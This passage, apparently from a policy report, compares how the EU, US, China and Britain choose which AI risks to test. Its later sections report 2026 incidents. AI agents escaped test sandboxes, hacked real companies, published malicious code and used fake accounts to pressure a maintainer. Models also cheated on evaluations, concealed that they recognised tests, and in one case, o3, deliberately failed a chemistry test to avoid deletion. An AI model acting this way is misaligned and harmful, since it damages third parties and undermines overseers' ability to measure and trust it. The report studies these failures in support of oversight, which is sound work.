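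The company therefore still designs the tests and, as CSET points out, sets the level of risk it will accept. The rule that it must write down its risk tiers beforehand at least makes it harder to change that level just before a launch. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is hard to reconcile with this rule.

The search for other risks gives companies more freedom. It covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Suppose a company finds that its new model gives lower ratings to job applicants who write in certain dialects, and it expects thousands of employers to use the model for screening. It would handle the problem in four steps:

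1. **List the possible risks.** The Code includes a set of examples that companies must draw on, among them non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health. Biased hiring therefore belongs on the list. The company must also take into account past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The harm grows with the number of employers, and the Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. But a systemic risk must also have three essential features. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, and it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that use the model.
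3. **Decide whether the risk is systemic.** The company could say no, because older models and even human recruiters also discriminate. Or it could say yes, because only a very capable model could replace so many recruiters at once.
4. **Act on the answer.** If the answer is yes, the company has to evaluate the bias and decide whether it is acceptable. If the answer is no, the Code doesn't require the company to test for it any further.

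The third step resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, and in both cases the company assesses its own product. A company could notice the bias, follow every step honestly and still decide not to measure it. Even if it accepts that discrimination is a systemic risk, it can use another standard if measurable tiers don't suit that risk, an option it doesn't have for the four specified risks.

The AI Office can challenge the company's answer. The company must send the AI Office a report describing how it searched for risks, and the AI Office can ask for records of key decisions. However, the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. The public may see even less, because companies have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company that has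 ruled out discrimination may therefore not have to publish its reasons. Job applicants have no formal part in the decision, although the Code suggests interviews and community consultations as ways to gather information.

A regulator also needs enough staff to question such judgments. In a statement Zacherl published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that watching developments at the frontier was "nobody's job", because existing staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

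### The dispute over fundamental rights

Some of the people who had negotiated the Act publicly protested the third draft. On March 25, 2025, members of the European Parliament and Spain's representative in the negotiations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president. They argued that the drafters were wrong to apply a capability test to each risk. The law already uses a model's capabilities or reach to determine whether to treat it as posing systemic risk. Once a model meets that test, they wrote, the company must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy.

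The Act's wording gives both sides some support. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is the drafters' strongest argument. But the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and an explanatory passage at the start of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. If "specific" means that only the most advanced models can cause the harm, hardly any rights violation would qualify. Some cyberattacks and propaganda campaigns might not qualify either, since people can carry them out with weaker models. The drafters' reading is defensible, but it covers all four of their risks only if "specific" is read fairly loosely.

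*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 16 organizations and individuals, supported the legislators and responded to other arguments for the short list. One argument was that a short list made compliance easier because companies could build on safety frameworks they already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks did not meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A list based on what companies already test would have the same gaps.

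The drafters also argued that the omitted risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The digital rights group CDT, which signed the letter, examined this claim in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a company can build a powerful model without running such a service.

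The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk applications, which include hiring tools, apply mainly to whoever makes the application. A small company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model may be unable to remove bias that comes from the model, and the developer may have told it little about the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, another signatory, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of certifying every car that uses them. The analogy suits faults in the model better than harms that depend on how an employer uses it, and biased hiring can involve both.

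The drafters' argument has weakened since then because one of the alternatives they relied on isn't available yet. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

CDT also disputed the idea that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. This is a good reason to test each new model for bias, but a single finding about one dialect doesn't show that discrimination generally gets worse as models improve.

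The drafters had good reasons to keep the list short. They wanted duties in proportion to the risk and expected them to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. A long list could also spread expert testing too thinly. In their final statement, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to clarify that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI. Their final text still gave critics part of what they wanted, because companies now have to consider risks to fundamental rights before setting them aside.

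### Evidence and influence

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made the opposite objection to the list. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the first draft gave too much weight to remote dangers. It considered weapons a distant concern and called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined. Hugging Face expected the main source of harm to be companies using immature AI in important places, which it said the draft almost entirely missed. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a global computer outage, and errors by systems that decide who receives unemployment benefits.

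These harms deserved more attention, and the final Code includes major accidents and critical infrastructure among its examples. The dismissal of loss of control looks weaker since an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's own systems. Requiring strong evidence of past harm would also exclude any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. The Code instead adopts the precautionary principle, under which companies should take a serious risk into account even when the science is incomplete.

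Hugging Face's argument about influence is stronger. It noted that several large developers had already published safety policies on the same subjects as the draft, so they would easily accept those subjects. Smaller developers, many of whom use Hugging Face's platform, had less money for specialized testing and would benefit more from shared, public research. Hugging Face had an interest in that outcome too, but the draft did overlap with the large companies' policies.

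Companies also had better access to the people writing the Code. Although model developers made up only 4% of the first plenary, they had their own workshops, and CSIS predicted that the most important discussions would happen there. Torchio and Goodger cite an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to the Commission. Experts in the working groups reported that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. The US government also pressured the EU.

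The workshops had a legitimate purpose, since developers know which tests are feasible. But the code was voluntary, so its success depended on companies that could refuse to sign. The civil society groups feared that this put the chairs under "huge pressure to minimise the Code". The timing fits that suspicion, because the drafters dropped discrimination from the required list while access was becoming a problem. But it doesn't prove capture, since the drafters also had a legal argument for the change, and companies failed to get rid of other unwelcome duties, such as evaluation by outside experts.

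### Signatures and enforcement

By July 30, 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta, which must show in another way that it evaluates its models and reduces their systemic risks.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

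The Code's first major test may involve what happens before a model is released. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Those events fall under cyber offence and perhaps loss of control, so neither company could easily argue that the risks were outside the Code.

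They could argue that the tests themselves were outside the law. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a finished model but might have little power over an accident during its development. Signatories to the Code do agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But a voluntary code can't extend the law to activities that the Act exempts.

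Torchio and Goodger had already identified a related weakness in 2025. Regulators may learn of a new danger too late because full reports are due only when a model goes on the market. They want the Code's next review, due by 2027, to require interim reports before release and to add discrimination to the list of systemic risks.

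## Tests written by governments in the United States, China and Britain

The EU names four risks and leaves companies to design the tests for them. Governments can also write tests themselves, or specify them so closely that companies have little say over what they cover. The United States, China and Britain all do this to some extent, but they differ in how much outsiders can learn about how the government chose what to test.

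### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, set up a secret test of how well AI models can hack. President Trump signed it on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The process has five steps:

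1. A group of agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), builds a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and sets a threshold. The order gave them 60 days.
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
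4. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A May draft had called for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

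The order does not specify what should happen if a model is found to be very good at hacking, and it states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request.

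The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its evidence of pressure is strong, since OpenAI itself said the government had asked for the limit. But both interventions came before the August deadline for the benchmark meant to identify which models to restrict. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that the GPT-5.6 case left basic matters undefined, including when the 30 days start and what happens when they end. It recommends that companies be free to release their models after that period.

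### What the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only hacking. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend that it also cover weapons and the ability to speed up AI research. They want the NSA to consider models that companies use internally and don't plan to release, and they note that independent evaluators have no apparent role in the benchmarking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could also decline to take part, and that the criteria could be too narrow or the review too short.

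The agencies also had to write a framework for working with developers. The White House announced in August that it had met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

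Officials showed the framework to selected companies on August 4. Axios reported that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are essentially relying on memory. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It does not cover companies with open models, which anyone can download.

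Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that leaving out open models excludes the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The government can still download and test those models, but only once they are public. Smaller American developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies not invited to the August meeting could not read the resulting text. The three companies had a chance to shape rules that apply to them, and outsiders cannot tell without the text whether they used that chance to their advantage.

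By early September, the framework had become part of a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The NSA's deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

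### The civilian center that was already testing models

A civilian body in the US Commerce Department had been testing frontier models for some time before the order. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump had made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026.

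The center made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

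NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mission as leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This covers some of what the order omits, but the focus on demonstrable risks could make it harder to include dangers with little evidence so far, such as loss of control. The center also looks for covert malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but its mission statement does not include an equivalent task for American systems.

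A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The center has continued to publish some work. NIST lists pages on two Chinese models released after the order, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people perform tasks, which is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's classified criteria will not go through the public comment process that usually accompanies federal standards.

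The center has also helped Scale AI, one of the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, develop a 600-question test of chemical risks called DualChem, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The questions cover knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

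Scale ran DualChem on about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, while the best got about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A test that only counted correct answers would not have shown this. Scale would like to build more such tests for the government "across any domains that they care about", so it has a commercial reason to encourage more testing, but the government chose chemistry.

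### China's quotas for test questions

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It followed TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The "T" in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but companies use it for the safety assessment they submit to the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

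| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |

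The first group makes up at least 20% of a 2,000-question bank, but some of its risks, such as pornography and violence, are not political in the usual sense. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: subverting state power or the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism. These three account for at least 150 questions, or 7.5%. The minimums for all 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a company decides how to use the other 870 and could make the political share much larger.

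To pass, a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 questions. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and it samples 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The set it should answer includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China at all.

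These rules protect some subjects better than others. Suppose a company has exactly 2,000 questions, 20 of them about privacy, and its model gets every privacy question wrong. That lowers its expected score by one percentage point. A model that failed all 150 of the plainly political questions would lose 7.5 points and could still pass the main test. But there is a second check, using questions the model should refuse, which covers only the first two groups, political content and discrimination, and not privacy. It has at least 20 questions for each risk, so a model that failed on the three political risks would fail at least 60 of 500 questions, or 12%, and would probably miss the 95% target.

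The list has no separate entries for bioweapons, hacking or loss of control. TC260-003 urged companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no minimum number of questions for them. Companies also write their own question banks, so the state controls the questions' subjects more tightly than their difficulty. A company could meet every quota with easy questions, although regulators can test a model with their own questions before approving it.

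### Britain's choice of scope

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, chooses its own research priorities and tests models that developers agree to share. It has no published quotas. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

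The institute's original plans had included harms to society such as bias, so a person turned down for a job because of a biased model had less reason to expect its help after the announcement than before. Ministers presented the announcement as a sharper focus, not a change in the institute's work.

In practice, the institute interprets "security" broadly. Its May 2025 research agenda covers hacking, dangerous chemistry and biology, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people and the resilience of society. The institute also tests for self-replication, one of the gaps that Prandi and colleagues found. Its researchers helped run a study in which 19 models tried to change the political opinions of about 77,000 people in Britain. So researchers can already measure an important part of manipulation, although OpenAI considers the field too new.

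Cybersecurity remains a large part of the work. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safeguards switched off. Turning off safeguards helps show what a model can do if someone gets past them.

### Secret questions and secret lists

Secrecy has two advantages for a hacking test. Developers cannot train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions they have never seen. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this reason for keeping the DualChem questions private, telling FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Publishing a test can also be dangerous. A good hacking benchmark may contain working attacks, and other countries could learn from the NSA's threshold which abilities the United States finds most alarming.

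But only people with access to the NSA's benchmark can notice what it omits. Patients knew what arthritis trials measured, so they could notice that the trials were neglecting fatigue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the judgment of whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

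That would be a good way to find technical errors but a weaker way to find missing risks, because centers that already work for defence agencies may share the agencies' view of which risks matter. Publishing the list of risks would help more, and the questions could stay secret. DualChem's questions are private, but its subject, size and overall results are public. Chinese companies can keep their question banks private, while anyone can read the list of 31 risks and see that it omits bioweapons. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of attack it tests for and how much effort it puts into each, while keeping the attacks themselves and the threshold secret.

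A published list of tests can still serve the government that wrote it. China's standard requires companies to test for politically unacceptable speech, and publishing that requirement makes the censorship visible but no more acceptable to the people it silences. The standard also requires at least 450 questions on discrimination. The American order does not mention discrimination, and the British government told its institute not to focus on it. The Center for American Progress worries that an American administration could secretly demand changes to what models say as a condition of release. It gives no example of this under the framework, but such a demand would be hard to discover while the framework is secret. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, told Nolan that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", and she co-sponsored a bill to put it under civilian leadership.

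Governments can revise tests much faster than public standards. China expects companies to update their questions at least once a month, but its national standard took effect 20 months after TC260-003 and kept the same 31 risks. The NSA can change its benchmark without public comment, which is useful when models gain new hacking skills within weeks. Britain's institute can add a test without waiting for a new law or standard, but ministers likewise needed only a single announcement to move bias out of its focus. Developers can still decline to give the institute a model to test.

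## Failures discovered during the 2026 cybersecurity tests

A panel, legislature or agency can only list dangers that somebody has already thought of, but red-teaming can find others. In the clearest recent case, which began by accident, developers learned in the summer of 2026 that models taking hacking tests had broken into real organizations' systems.

### How the break-ins came to light

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its hacking tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. The two affected organizations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

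All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. The model had to find a secret piece of information in a fictional company's network. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it, and staff came across the missing records in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious as these.

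| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally making its exercise impossible | It tried to give up eight times, but a fault kept the exercise running |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognized that the company was real and carried on |
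| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it | It used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's application | It stopped when it realized that the target was real |

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident with Mythos 5, although here the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that this did no real-world harm.

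Other companies had also disclosed cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic drew on those as well as its own when it built new tests.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. The models had mostly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted these statements as sincere.

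Over the following weeks, researchers investigated further by replaying Mythos 5's run from chosen points and changing the evidence it saw. Making the outside systems look more real hardly changed what the model did, although it made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same evidence, without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

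Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company also conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It already knew that the company was real, so further proof did not change its behavior. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Although the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 incidents look alike from the outside, catching both would take two tests, one of how a model weighs evidence (for Mythos 5) and one of whether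 it checks for permission (for Opus 4.7).

The investigation also found that Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is stuck. The version trained without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o that users had liked. In both cases the developer had weak evidence of a behaviour problem, clear evidence that people preferred the model, and no test precise enough to show whether the problem was real.

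### From accident to standing test

Anthropic says it had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. It has since built three scenarios based on the incidents and made them a standard part of its pre-release testing. An AI system simulates the surrounding world in each scenario, so no real organization is at risk.

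| What the scenario measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a severely harmful action in an unsolvable hacking exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox (the closed environment) during other technical work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Runs that attacked a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row's scenario, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The zeros in that row are more informative because this result shows that a model can fail the scenario.

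For the second row, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication, but its own results show the older Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox in 70% of runs. This is a good argument for turning an accident into a test, because the accident drew attention to Mythos 5, and the test revealed the same behavior in a model that had no such incident.

By November, Anthropic's safety reports regularly covered these failures. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the report on Mythos 5.2 has one section on publishing harmful material in public software repositories and another on sandbox escapes. In one set of tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking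 behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

Weakening the sandbox makes the result depend more on whether a model is willing to cross a boundary than on whether it has the skill. It also makes a rare failure common enough to count. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so comparing two models by repeating ordinary exercises would be far too slow. The fall from 39% to about 3% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% probably isn't.

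The sandbox test leaves out much of what went wrong in the spring. The connection was open, so Opus 4.7 didn't need to break out of anything. Its error was to assume it had permission, and a model could score perfectly on respecting the sandbox and still make that mistake. The real runs also lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Opus 4.7 had taken more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company. Anthropic says it is adapting its evaluations to include runs of thousands of steps. A simple count of crossings would also score reading one stray file the same as raiding a database.

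One model has already done well on one of these tests and badly elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's scenario, but Anthropic also reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Training may also explain part of the improvement. Anthropic now makes some training tasks deliberately impossible and rewards the model for stopping, which is close to what the new scenarios test, so models may be learning to recognize that kind of exercise. The results of a separate test of biased reasoning are somewhat reassuring, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored lowest of the 11 models tested even though Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained them.

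One of the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute now uses an AI monitor to count how often models break the rules of its hacking exercises, as it explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model in the analysis tried to break them at least some of the time, and more capable models did not cheat more. When the institute asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

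### Models that suspect a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes their scores harder to interpret. In March 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic described a test in which Claude 3 Opus had to find one sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. The model found it and added that somebody might have put it there to see whether it was paying attention. The test wasn't designed to measure this awareness, but testers now measure it routinely and call it evaluation awareness.

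The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier tests by the institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

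A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, but testers have very few cases without suspicion to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that the 96% rate of suspicion also applied to the weakened-sandbox test, and that the model crossed the boundary in 2.8% of the cases where it was suspicious and 10% of those where it wasn't. Its overall rate would be 0.96 × 2.8% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 3.1%. A model that crossed 3.1% of the time regardless of suspicion would get the same score, but the first model would cross the boundary more than three times as often in ordinary use, where it had no reason to suspect a test.

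Testers also can't assume that the real rate is worse. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's unsolvable hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Suspicion can also distort tests of ability. O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 read in a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then submitted enough wrong answers to fail.

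Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. Their replications of the British incident support this, because Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they knew someone was testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

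More measurement could help settle this. Anthropic uses readouts of a model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. It found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company says little about whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Readers of the safety report need to know both. O'Brien wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals so they can suppress the awareness and see what changes.

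### Where people look

By searching its records, Anthropic found a failure that its own list had missed. The failure involved details that a panel would have struggled to invent, such as a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. But the January incident had been in those records for about seven months. Anthropic searched only because OpenAI had published a failure of its own, and it looked for signs of internet access. That kind of search can't detect a model that gave thousands of people slightly worse advice.

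Vivid failures also get tests faster. Within about six weeks of its first disclosure, Anthropic had turned a handful of break-ins into three standing test scenarios. Those tests were justified, since some of the harm was real and a more capable model could do far more. But a biased hiring recommendation leaves no evidence as obvious as a stolen password, and the applicant may never learn that a model was involved. OpenAI's flattering update is a partial exception, because millions of people could see the flattery themselves. A suite built only from discovered failures would gradually fill up with dramatic, well-recorded events.

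Developers also own most of those records. Anthropic chose what to search and what to publish, and its first account was more favorable to its models than its second. It deserves credit for correcting itself publicly and giving METR wide access, but it could have chosen not to do either.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a way for outsiders to add their own discoveries, based on software security, where companies have long invited strangers to report bugs. Researchers would file standardized reports of flaws and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a flaw in one company's model often turns up in another's.

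The proposal would uncover some harms that don't appear in developers' records, because users and specialists see how a model's answers affect people. It would have done little about the break-ins at Anthropic, because the victims the company contacted hadn't noticed them.

Developers have adopted the idea only in part. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. Those programmes paid outsiders to attack defences the companies had already decided to build, so someone who noticed that ChatGPT had started flattering its users could not have claimed a reward.

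## Who pays, chooses and limits the outside evaluators

Developers also set many of the terms for the outside organizations that evaluate their models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Developers had done 68% of these themselves. The same few outside organizations appeared repeatedly in different companies' reports, and some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

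### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in any model's training data. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which solved just over 25%.

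OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged this in its paper on the day OpenAI announced o3, and Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had kept it from doing so earlier. The funding drew wide attention only in January, when one of Epoch AI's contractors complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder, more than 60 of them had not known.

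Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI kept for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally.

Epoch AI had the idea for the benchmark and approached several funders before OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI chose to fund the proposal but did not dictate its subject. A developer that pays for a mathematics test and turns down a test for manipulation has still influenced what the field measures, even if it never writes or edits a question.

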